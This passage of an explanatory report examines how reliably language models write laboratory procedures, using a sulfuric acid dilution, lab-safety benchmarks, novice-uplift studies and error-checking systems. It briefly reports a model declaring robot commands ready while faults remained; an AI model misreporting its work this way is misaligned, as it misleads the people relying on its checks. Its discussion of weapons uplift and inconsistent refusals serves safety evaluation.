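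Two different methods can also check each other. EMA lists comparison with a second procedure, ideally one based on a different principle of measurement, among the ways to verify accuracy. For the dilution, one plan might measure the acid by volume and another by mass. Concentrated acid at 18 M is about 96 percent sulfuric acid by mass and has a density of 1.84 g/mL, and one mole of sulfuric acid weighs 98.08 g:

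By volume: 55.6 mL × 1.84 g/mL = 102.3 g

By mass: 98.08 g ÷ 0.96 = 102.2 g

The two plans agree to within rounding. If the first had called for 27.8 mL, the result would have been 51.2 g, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. The check is weaker when one model writes both plans, because both may contain the same wrong assumption about the stock.

Variety also has drawbacks. Changing the order of harmless steps requires no new rules, but a different method has its own critical steps and tolerances, which someone has to work out. Records are also harder to compare when each batch follows a different method. Most laboratories will therefore want variety while they are choosing a method and a single written version once the work begins.

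## When variation or error becomes a chemical hazard

Most faults in a dilution plan only waste a litre of solution, but a few can put someone in hospital. A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, such as a bottle of concentrated acid. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Every plan for the dilution involves the same hazard, but the risk depends on the plan's instructions for handling the acid.

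### How a changed step causes an accident

Sulfuric acid gives off heat when it mixes with water, whichever liquid goes in first. The danger depends on how much liquid there is to absorb that heat. The table gives rough estimates from a textbook formula for the heat of mixing, calculated on the assumption that the liquids mix evenly and lose no heat to the surroundings.

| What someone pours | Heat released | Liquid that absorbs it | Temperature rise |
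|---|---|---|---|
| 55.6 mL of acid into 700 mL of water | 63 kJ | 802 g | About 20 °C |
| The first 30 mL of water onto 55.6 mL of acid | 30 kJ | 132 g | More than 100 °C |
| 556 mL of acid into 700 mL of water | 440 kJ | 1,720 g | About 100 °C |

The sound plan, in the first row, leaves the flask warm. In the second row, half as much heat goes into a sixth as much liquid, and strong acid needs less heat per gram than water to warm up, so the mixture becomes hot enough to boil water. In a real flask, the liquids do not mix evenly at first because water is less dense than the acid and floats on it. A thin layer boils and throws acid out of the flask.

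In the third row, the steps are in the right order, but a misplaced decimal point has multiplied the amount of acid by ten. The mixture gets about as hot as it does in the reversed plan, and it no longer fits in a 1-litre flask. A chemist who pours slowly would probably feel the heat and stop, but a robot without a temperature sensor would keep pouring.

Leaving out a step often causes harm indirectly. If a plan omits protective equipment, any splash that happens is more dangerous. A missing label may harm a colleague who finds the flask a week later and mistakes the contents for water.

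Other procedures have similar faults, such as the sodium hydride and sodium hydroxide mix-up described earlier. In an interview for *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research* (Smith, 2025), Gabe Gomes, whose research group built Coscientist, warns that a model's made-up answers can be dangerous in chemistry. A model might suggest mixing incompatible chemicals or give a wrong synthesis procedure. Gomes recommends connecting models to databases and specialised software so that they don't rely only on their training.

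### Expected harm

A laboratory can combine the likelihood and the severity of faults in one figure. Suppose that a model's plans for a task fall into several variants, where variant v has probability pᵥ and severity sᵥ. The *expected harm* is the average severity over many runs:

expected harm = Σ pᵥ × sᵥ

The figures below are invented. One unit of severity is the cost of throwing away a spoiled litre and starting again.

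| Plan | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Filled to the mark before cooling | 3% | 1 | 0.03 |
| No label | 2% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Acid before water | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2.00 |

The expected harm is 2.13, and 94 percent of it comes from a plan that appears once in 1,000 runs. If the model's developer fixed the other two faults, the share of sound plans would rise from 94.9 to 99.9 percent, but the expected harm would fall by only 6 percent.

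Testing can easily miss the variant that matters most. In 300 runs, there is a 74 percent chance that no plan puts the acid in first. If none does, the laboratory would estimate the expected harm at about 0.13, a sixteenth of its true value.

The severity of 2,000 is a guess, and nobody can measure it precisely, but the conclusion is not very sensitive to it. With a severity of 200, the acid-first plan would still account for 61 percent of the expected harm. A scale with a low ceiling is a bigger problem. On the scale from the earlier section, where the worst violation scores 1.0 and a missing label 0.5, the acid-first plan would account for only 5 percent.

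The sum also leaves out the person or machine that acts on the plan. If cᵥ is the chance that someone catches variant v before carrying it out, then

expected harm = Σ pᵥ × (1 − cᵥ) × sᵥ

An experienced chemist who notices 99 of every 100 acid-first plans reduces their contribution from 2.00 to 0.02. A student who notices half of them reduces it to 1.00, and a robot that has no rule about the order leaves it at 2.00. For this fault, the same model is therefore a hundred times more dangerous with the robot than with the experienced chemist.

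### How well models recognise laboratory hazards

To calculate this sum for a real model, a laboratory would need to know how often each dangerous variant occurs. The two main benchmarks of laboratory safety instead measure whether a model recognises a danger when asked about it.

*LabSafety Bench* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026, has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images. It also has 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks, in which a model must name the hazards or predict the consequences of an action. In one scenario, a technician working near cardboard boxes mixes chemicals that release toxic gases. A model's sample answer names a chemical spill and a blocked exit but omits exposure to the gases. A reader who didn't already know about the gases could easily think the answer was complete.

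The researchers tested 19 models. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at about 87 percent, but no model scored above 70 percent on identifying hazards in the scenarios. Picking the right danger from a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, which a model has to do when it writes a procedure.

A second benchmark showed the same gap with robots. For *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) used a robot's cameras to film a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and set 164 tasks in these scenes. Models first answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions. In a more open test, they had to list what was unsafe in each scene, name the type of hazard, rate the task's risk on a four-level scale and write a plan. The robot should stop and alert a person at the third level and refuse the task at the fourth.

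The table shows the results for people with relevant training and for five of the more than 30 models. The third column is the average of all the scores in the open test except the rate of underestimation.

| | Multiple choice | Open test | Plans that matched the expert's | High-risk tasks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 85.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 32.9% |
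| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 34.3% |
| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 40.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 32.9% | 28.6% |

The multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how often a model underestimates high-risk tasks, shown in the last column. OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score of the 25 models in the main results, yet it underestimated nearly half of the high-risk tasks. Sun and colleagues report that models that reason before answering tend to underestimate risks less, but o3, which also reasons first, did worse on this measure than the older GPT-4o.

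Models that spotted more of the unsafe factors in a scene also judged the high-risk tasks better. GPT-5.2 found about 70 percent of the factors on the experts' lists, but only about 42 percent of the factors it named were on those lists. The models had particular trouble with transparent glassware because they paid more attention to opaque, high-contrast objects. They also did much worse when the researchers removed the written safety rules from the prompt.

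The planning scores need careful interpretation. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave its own plans an average score of 78.4, although only 32.9 percent of them matched the expert's plan. Trained people's plans averaged 88.4, and 85.4 percent of them matched. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap in GPT-4o's results to the judge's leniency, but some of it may also come from sound plans that differ from the expert's. The researchers treat the share of matching plans mainly as a reference.

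Neither paper's main text reports asking a model the same question more than once. This matters especially for *LABSHIELD*, which ran its models at a sampling temperature of 0.7, where answers normally vary. Most of the percentages in the last column fit a total of about 70 high-risk tasks, so GPT-5.2 probably underestimated 23 of them. It might underestimate the same 23 every time. If instead every task had a 32.9 percent chance of being underestimated in each run, GPT-5.2 would underestimate about 86 percent of them at least once in five runs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by only about seven tasks, and a second run might change that difference.

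No scores on either benchmark seem to have appeared for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may well recognise more hazards, but a better score would still not show how often they write dangerous plans, because neither benchmark counts faults in full chemical procedures written by a model.

### Do errors hold back people who intend harm?

People who want a safe result can still have accidents, but a procedure that works is also dangerous if the person using it wants to cause harm. AI developers therefore assess whether their models could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

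One argument holds that unreliable models offer novices limited help, because a long procedure fails if any critical step is wrong and a novice cannot tell which ones are. If a procedure has 20 critical steps, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, a reader who catches no errors ends up with a correct procedure 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

A reader who catches and corrects four out of five errors raises the chance of success to 99 percent for each step and 82 percent for the whole procedure. Errors that seriously hinder a novice are therefore only a small obstacle for an expert, who needs less help anyway.

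There are two main replies. The first is that capable users can check the answers, so the errors were never much protection against them. The second is that models improve, and any protection their errors provide disappears as the errors do. When a model writes each step correctly 99 percent of the time, the novice also has an 82 percent chance of getting a correct procedure, without having learned anything.

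Neither reply settles how much a correct text helps someone with no practical skill. A written plan may not keep a novice from holding a pipette badly or failing to notice that a sample has spoiled. Two studies from 2026 measured how much models help novices, but both concern biology rather than chemistry and used models from 2025.

#### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial by Active Site and METR mentioned earlier. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Participants worked independently for eight weeks on five tasks, each with a goal but no protocol.

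The main outcome was whether a participant completed a sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). The *risk ratio*, the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

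The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In a task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of people reached the step in the group with models. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

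The transcripts give some support to the argument about errors. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for the cell task, but often recommended the wrong materials in another task that depended on choosing specific ones. People with models requested their first materials sooner than people without them, but requested the correct ones about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, but they did not test this by giving the same models to experts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that part of the difficulty lay in skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

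#### Novices at a computer

The benefit was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with no scientific background alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 had a technical background, and each typically did one task, either with or without models.

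Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. The study's summary says novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are p ÷ (1 − p), so an accuracy of 5 percent means odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18 percent.

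The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often scored higher still, so the novices were not making full use of them.

In the study, about 83 percent of novices with models tried to verify the answers they were given, but they were still overconfident. When they reported being 100 percent confident, they scored only about 0.45 out of 1 on average. Novices without models were more overconfident, averaging about 0.35 at the same reported confidence.

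The two studies are compatible because they measured different things, with different tasks and participants. A correct answer completes a problem on a computer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out. How far either result applies to chemistry is unknown. Chemical work also depends on practical skill, but its tasks and sources of error are different, and no comparable trial seems to exist.

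### How developers assess reliability in chemistry

When developers release new models, they publish their own assessments in safety reports called *system cards*. These reports have given less attention to chemistry than to biology. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* described evaluations at a leading developer that prioritised biological risk and included no internal or external test of chemical risk.

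Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers chemistry through the judgement of experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. Its automated tests covered only biology. The experts scored the help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (advice on the level of a world-leading specialist). Two chemistry experts found the model's help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third scored it 0.

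With only three experts, the split could reflect their fields, their questions, how they used the model or differences between runs. The published scores cannot separate these explanations, and their average would not match any of the experts' experiences.

Anthropic lists errors similar to those in the earlier sections. The model got scale wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. It was too optimistic at first but readily corrected its plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This supports the view that errors hold back novices more than experts, although Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened. The experts generally used a version without the usual safety training, which may have made the errors more pronounced.

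Anthropic weighs these errors differently at two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 can do this, assumes that it can, and relies on safeguards such as automatic filters and restricted access. At the higher level, a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 cannot, partly because it makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

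The conclusion about the higher level therefore depends partly on the model staying unreliable, and may not last. In June 2026, Anthropic had already called the same judgement about an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, "much less clear" than for its predecessors. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges the company to run more evaluations with people and to carry out independent risk assessments. ("CB" stands for chemical and biological.)

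In the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI also put the product in its High category for biological and chemical capability as a precaution, although it did not have definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The safeguards can also be unreliable. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each under varying settings. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests did not always get the same decision to refuse, partly help or comply. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a defence counts as successful only if it holds on every attempt in a series.

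### When consistency helps and when it harms

Making a model more consistent does not by itself reduce the expected number of accidents. Suppose Model A writes a plan that puts the acid first in one run out of 1,000. Model B gives everyone the same plan, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of putting the acid first. If 10,000 people ask for the procedure, the expected number of dangerous plans is ten for both models. Model A would give a dangerous plan to about ten people, while Model B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving one to all 10,000 and would otherwise give one to nobody.

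A chemist can read Model B's one plan and know whether it is safe for everybody, whereas 300 plans from Model A would probably all look fine. Consistency lowers the risk of an accident if the repeated plan is safe, and makes it easier to find out whether it is. But if the plan has a fault and nobody catches it, every user is exposed to the same danger.

Recent models can be consistent in this way on open-ended work. Both experts and generalists told Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design no matter how they worded their requests.

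For misuse, consistency matters most to people who cannot judge a plan. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of planning a long procedure correctly on each run. An expert who can recognise a correct plan and asks ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one. A novice who has to pick a plan blindly has a 20 percent chance. If the model becomes right every time, the expert's chance rises by 11 percentage points and the novice's by 80. If it becomes wrong every time, neither gets a correct plan.

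Consistency may therefore raise the risk of misuse when the repeated plan is correct. It also protects a student diluting acid, who can't pick out the one good plan among ten either. A developer can't make a model unreliable only for people with bad intentions, so it has to control who receives help with dangerous procedures. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, since no published trial seems to have given novices stable and unstable versions of the same model and compared what they could do with each.

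## Methods that make plans more stable and catch errors

A laboratory can constrain a plan while the model writes it, compare several runs, or check the finished plan. Some of these methods only make runs agree, while others check a plan against something outside the model, such as a rule, a simulation or a chemist's knowledge.

### Fixing the format of each step

The simplest method is to tell the model exactly how to write a step. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) asked five models to plan a qPCR experiment for a pipetting robot. Every liquid transfer had to follow one sentence pattern, with slots for the volume, reagent, starting well and destination. The prompts in *Supplementary Information for PRISM* (2026) also forbid ranges of values and shorthand such as "repeat for wells". A plan in this format could not call for "some water", and a program could compare two plans slot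 by slot.

However, models don't always follow the format. GPT-5 did, but the two Claude and two Gemini models broke it in every setting. Supplying more of the content made a clearer difference. The average F1 across the five models was 0.88 when a single model received the exact volumes and well positions, compared with 0.65 when it had to work them out. The gap is approximate because the two settings used slightly different criteria.

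A laboratory can also give every run the same source documents. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, the agent ran its own searches for 30 repeated research plans, and even the three papers it read most often appeared in only 73 to 90 percent of the plans, depending on the model and the experiment. Using the same documents would remove this variation, but any error in them could then reach every plan.

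### Training on steps, order and meaning

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, an ICLR 2026 paper, describes Thoth, a model trained to write biology protocols in a fixed format called "Sketch-and-Fill". The model first reasons about the task, then sketches each step as a record with one action, the objects involved and the parameters. It then expands each record into a sentence and adds safety notes at the end. For the acid step, the record might contain "add", "sulfuric acid" and "55.6 mL, slowly, with stirring".

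The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it on protocols and worked examples. In a final stage, they scored its plans against reference protocols and adjusted the model towards plans with higher scores. A plan scores zero if a section is missing or if the sentences don't match the records. Otherwise,

reward = step-count score × (order score + content score)

If the reference has N steps and the plan has d more or fewer, the step-count score is

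cos(πd ÷ 2M)

where M is 0.6 × N, rounded down. The score is zero when d reaches M, and long-winded steps reduce it further. For the six-step dilution, M is 3, so a plan with one step missing scores 0.87 and a plan with two missing scores 0.5.

The order score is 1 if the plan's actions match the reference sequence, or if removing steps from just one of the two would make them match. Otherwise, it is 0. The content score compares the objects and parameters of matching steps and can reach 1.5.

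| Model | Number of steps | Strict order | Kendall's tau × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 24.3 | 11.2 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5 | 18.8 | 11.4 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44.0 | 24.0 | 70.3 |
| Thoth | 53.0 | 25.5 | 73.3 |

Thoth did better than much larger models, but it passed the strict ordering test only about a quarter of the time. Some of the rejected plans may be sound, since the test would reject a dilution plan that puts the water before the protective equipment.

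The choice of reward mattered. When the researchers rewarded similarity of wording instead, the model's text resembled the reference more closely, with BLEU rising from 43.6 to 45.5, but it ordered the steps worse, with tau falling from 73.3 to 52.4.

The order score can still miss a mistake in the dilution because it compares actions without their objects. If a plan uses "add" for both liquids, the sequence of actions is the same whichever liquid goes first. Only the content score changes, and the acid-first plan receives at least 80 percent of the maximum reward. A plan whose only error is omitting the label receives 87 percent.

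### Voting among several runs

A user can also run the same request several times and keep the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) recommends it to life scientists. In one of its examples, a model should detect that a text combines parts of two different articles. A single run can miss this, but the majority of five runs detected it.

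Voting works best for short answers. Self-consistency assumes that the final answer comes from a fixed set of candidates (*Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, 2025), which is roughly true of an acid volume but not of a long plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and for each step the model independently chooses one version 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. Two runs then agree on any given step 82 percent of the time, but on all 20 steps only about 2 percent of the time (0.82²⁰), so ten runs may well contain no two identical plans to vote for.

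Voting on the order of each pair of steps can fail too. Suppose three runs order the first three steps, protective equipment (P), water (W) and label (L), as PWL, WLP and LPW, then continue with acid, cooling and filling. All three plans are sound. Two put P before W, two put W before L, and two put L before P, but no single plan can satisfy all three majorities. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation* therefore proposes a voting method for structured outputs that also accounts for their constraints. In the dilution, a program could choose the acid volume by majority vote across runs and take the order from written rules.

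Voting cannot remove an error that most runs share. GPT-4 gave the same wrong molecular weight in all ten conversations described earlier, so a majority vote would have selected it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting makes small models worse on most hard science problems. This is expected if the models' most common answer to a hard problem is usually wrong.

### Guiding a model towards one answer

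*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) has the model choose among its answers instead of taking a vote. The model paraphrases a question four times, answers each version, and shortens the answers to one or two words. It then receives the different answers as a multiple-choice list and picks one for each version of the question.

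The method raised GPT-4's consistency on 817 general-knowledge questions from 48.2 to 90.0 out of 100, as measured by a program that estimates whether one answer implies another. Part of the increase comes from the format, because answers chosen from a short list match more easily than free-text answers. When the researchers use the method to create training data, the list also includes the known correct answer, which a chemist with a new question would not have.

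Researchers used GPT-4's consistent answers to train smaller models. With a light form of training, the consistency of Llama 2 7B rose from 21.8 to 26.5, and the share of its answers that people judged correct rose from 49.9 to 53.1 percent. Ordinary training without the consistent answers raised that share to 52.3 percent, so using them added only 0.8 percentage points. Training for consistency also significantly reduced scores on a test of arithmetic word problems, which is a drawback when a model needs to calculate volumes.

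The method did poorly on long answers, raising the consistency of Llama 3 8B only from 8.4 to 14.0 on questions that call for a detailed explanation. Raj and colleagues note that their measure gives low scores even to long answers with the same meaning, so the true consistency may be higher. A laboratory procedure would present the same difficulty, and a one- or two-word summary could not preserve its steps.

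### Dividing the work among agents

PRISM also splits planning among four agents. One searches the web for the procedure, one writes the plan, one lists its faults and one corrects them. The corrected plan goes back to the agent that lists faults, for up to three rounds. For comparison, a single model did all of this work.

Hsu and colleagues' qPCR scores don't support their conclusion that dividing the work among four agents produces more correct plans. With detailed instructions, the average F1 was 0.81 for the four agents and 0.88 for the single model. With open-ended instructions, the averages were 0.63 and 0.65. Dividing the work helped GPT-5 and both Claude models on the open-ended task but made both Gemini models worse. GPT-5 also had an advantage because it had written the reference plan, using the four agents, before a biologist checked it.

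The case for using several agents is stronger for longer procedures. For Cell Painting, a multi-step method for staining the parts of a cell, single models often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order, while the four agents produced a consistent plan. A biologist reviewed those plans, but the comparison has no scores.

### Running the plan in a simulated laboratory

After planning, PRISM has a model turn the written plan into commands for several machines, then runs the commands in a virtual copy of the laboratory. The simulation detects collisions, missing plates and positions that the robot arm cannot reach. It sends the model a short description of the first error, such as a collision between a plate and the heating device, and the model rewrites the commands.

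Five of six models, all except GPT-5, initially tried to put a plate into a closed device, even though the prompt included an instruction to open it first. After one error message, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every instance of the mistake, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the instance in the message and needed another round of correction. A real robot then carried out one of the qPCR plans, and the wells with DNA gave a strong signal while the control wells did not.

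Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a model could find such errors without the simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that left two plates in the same place. When asked to check its work, the model found the conflict, but its correction blocked another position, which it fixed in a second review. It then declared the commands ready, although they still moved plates into closed devices and turned some plates the wrong way round.

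PRISM simulates only movement, not liquids or chemical reactions, so an acid plan that added the liquids in the wrong order would pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's commands passed after three rounds, but a researcher noticed that they left a seal on the plate, which would have spoiled the measurement. In another test, the models interpreted "room temperature" as anything from 22 to 25 °C, a difference that does not affect the simulated robot arm.

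### Repairing a faulty procedure

LabCompiler, Li and colleagues' system for converting protocols into graphs, first tries to repair the protocols. A model looks for faults and proposes the smallest change that would correct each one. A second stage compares the result with the original to check that the fault is gone and the rest is intact. If the check fails, the model tries again, up to 12 times. The system leaves a question for a person when the available evidence doesn't settle it, and it records the reason for every change.

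Li and colleagues planted one error in each of 2,000 biology protocols. Systems had to name the type of error and repair it. Two language models graded the repairs, giving full marks for a complete correction and half marks for a partial one. One version of LabCompiler could also use stored lessons from 400 other faulty protocols.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 5: type identified | LabCompiler: type identified | LabCompiler with memory: type identified | LabCompiler with memory: repair score |
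|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing critical step | 78.4% | 80.0% | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Vague action or amount | 47.4% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 35.3 |
| Wrong parameter or reagent | 79.4% | 78.8% | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Inconsistency between distant steps | 54.4% | 59.2% | 66.8% | 72.4 |

Without the memory, LabCompiler correctly classified only 59.2 percent of inconsistencies between steps, such as a protocol that prepares one number of samples and later supplies reagents for a different number. It may have detected some of the other 40.8 percent but misclassified them. Its repair score for inconsistencies between steps was 64.0.

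Missing steps show the opposite pattern. The version with memory nearly always detected that a step was missing but often failed to restore it properly. The model has to supply a missing step from knowledge of the experiment, whereas the text itself contains evidence of an inconsistency, such as two different numbers of samples.

The memory also raised correct identification of 259 errors that student teams had made in their own protocols, from 54.4 to 76.8 percent. Its benefit therefore isn't limited to planted errors. But every protocol in both tests contained errors, so the results don't show how often the system would alter a correct one.

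Li and colleagues also measured input robustness by rewriting each protocol ten times without changing its meaning, for example by converting units or replacing words, and comparing the resulting graphs with the original. The average scores were 95.8 out of 100 for the operations, 97.3 for their details and 98.2 for the relations between them. This is good evidence that rewording has little effect on the conversion, but it doesn't show that a model asked to write a new procedure would produce the same one each time.

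*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, which combines Thoth with other agents and software checks. Its robot code passed checks of syntax, parameters and equipment limits in 96.6 percent of 294 tasks, compared with 64.6 percent for the next-best system. Passing these checks did not guarantee a successful experiment. When the researchers tried to assemble DNA from short pieces, two stages failed in the laboratory, and the system successfully revised the procedure only after receiving those results.

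### Combining written rules with a model

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) checks robot programs against 22 written rules for common biology experiments. One rule requires a fresh pipette tip between a sample with DNA and a control without it. A language model reads the program together with the rules, lists any violations and gives a verdict. The model can follow the program's logic, which simple text matching cannot do, and the rules specify what to check.

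The test used 24 programs, 13 with a planted fault and 11 that the researchers took to be correct. Two of the 11 were tutorials that turned out to reuse a tip, so the adjusted score counts 15 faulty programs and nine sound ones. The best versions caught all 15 and raised one false alarm. F1 combines the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of faulty programs caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of faults missed. Here, the score is 30 ÷ (30 + 1 + 0), or 0.97.

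| Method | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|
| Rules and o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.97 |
| Rules and GPT-4o | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o without the rules | 0.79 |
| Rules with text matching, no model | 0.74 |

A program that flagged everything would score 30 ÷ (30 + 9), or 0.77. GPT-4o without rules did barely better because it raised eight false alarms. Text matching alone did worse because it missed five faults. Combining the two methods was therefore an improvement, and the open model Nemotron did as well as the best commercial models.

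The exact score is much less certain. The researchers repeatedly drew 24 programs at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, and recalculated F1. For the versions with rules, 95 percent of the results fell between roughly 0.88 and 1.00. Even this range is too optimistic, because the original results include no missed faults, so the redrawn samples can't either. By the formula in the section on acceptable variation, catching 15 of 15 faulty programs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18 percent. One false alarm in nine sound programs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.3 to 48 percent.

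Faults are also rarer in practice than in this test. If ten plans in 1,000 are dangerous and the check flags one sound plan in nine, it raises 110 false alarms alongside the ten real ones. A chemist who finds that 11 of every 12 flagged plans are harmless may stop taking the warnings seriously.

Each planted fault broke a written rule, so the score does not measure how well AEGIS finds dangers the rules don't cover.

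### Which errors each check can find

Rules, simulations, models and people have different blind spots. The table applies what these experiments found to errors from this and earlier sections.

| Error | Written rules | Movement simulation | Second model | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid before water | Yes, if someone wrote the rule | No | Probably, because the danger is well known | Yes, with experience |
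| 27.8 mL of acid instead of 55.6 mL | Yes, if a program recalculates it | No | Unless it makes the same mistake | Yes, if the reviewer recalculates it |
| Wrong molecular weight | Yes, with a database | No | Unless it makes the same mistake | Only by looking it up |
| Plate moved into a closed device | Yes, if a program tracks the lid | Yes | Often missed | Easy to overlook in a long script |
| Danger that nobody foresaw | No | Only if it causes a collision or similar fault | Possibly | Possibly |

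Checking the same plan repeatedly with rules or a simulation usually gives the same result, whereas the result of a language model's check can change between runs. A simulation can find physical conflicts without a separate rule for each one, but someone has to build and maintain it. A short program that tracks whether the lid is open would be enough to stop a plate from going into a closed device.

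Human review is also imperfect. The two faulty tutorials in the AEGIS test came from official collections for the robot, and the researchers had at first labelled them as correct. Three scientists who ranked protocols from ProtoPilot and six other systems agreed only moderately with one another.

None of the checks in the table can detect a pipette that fails to empty. AEGIS uses a camera to detect such faults. In live tests on its standard setting, it stopped the robot in all five runs with a missing tip and in three of five with too little red dye, but in none of five with too little water. The camera could not see clear liquid in a clear tip, so it may also miss faults with other colourless liquids, such as concentrated sulfuric acid.

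### When a method locks in a wrong plan

Voting can also make it harder to see which questions are difficult. Suppose that a model answers half of a laboratory's questions correctly 60 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent of the time, and that it gives only one wrong answer to each question. Two single runs agree 52 percent of the time. If each answer is instead chosen by a vote among 101 runs, two separate votes agree 96 percent of the time, but half of the chosen answers are still wrong. The laboratory then sees little of the disagreement that could have helped it identify the difficult questions.

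Few of the experiments measured how a method changes stability. Raj and colleagues compared answers to different wordings, and Li and colleagues compared graphs of reworded protocols. The Labware-Layout Planner reduced GPT-5.4's distinct valid layouts from 11 to two in the 50 identical runs of the robot task described earlier. The main tests of Thoth, PRISM, AEGIS and ProtoPilot measured correctness or whether a robot could run the plan. Those systems may well make plans more stable, but a laboratory would have to repeat the same request many times with and without them to find out.

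The order of the methods also matters. Comparing several independent runs before any vote shows where the model is unsure. A chemist can then settle those points, check the amounts against a database or a calculation, and test the order of the steps against written rules. Saving one version for reuse makes sense only after this work is done.

A saved plan should also list the stock concentration it was calculated for. If the next bottle is 18.5 M instead of 18 M, following the same plan produces a 1.03 M solution every time, which is outside the 2 percent tolerance.
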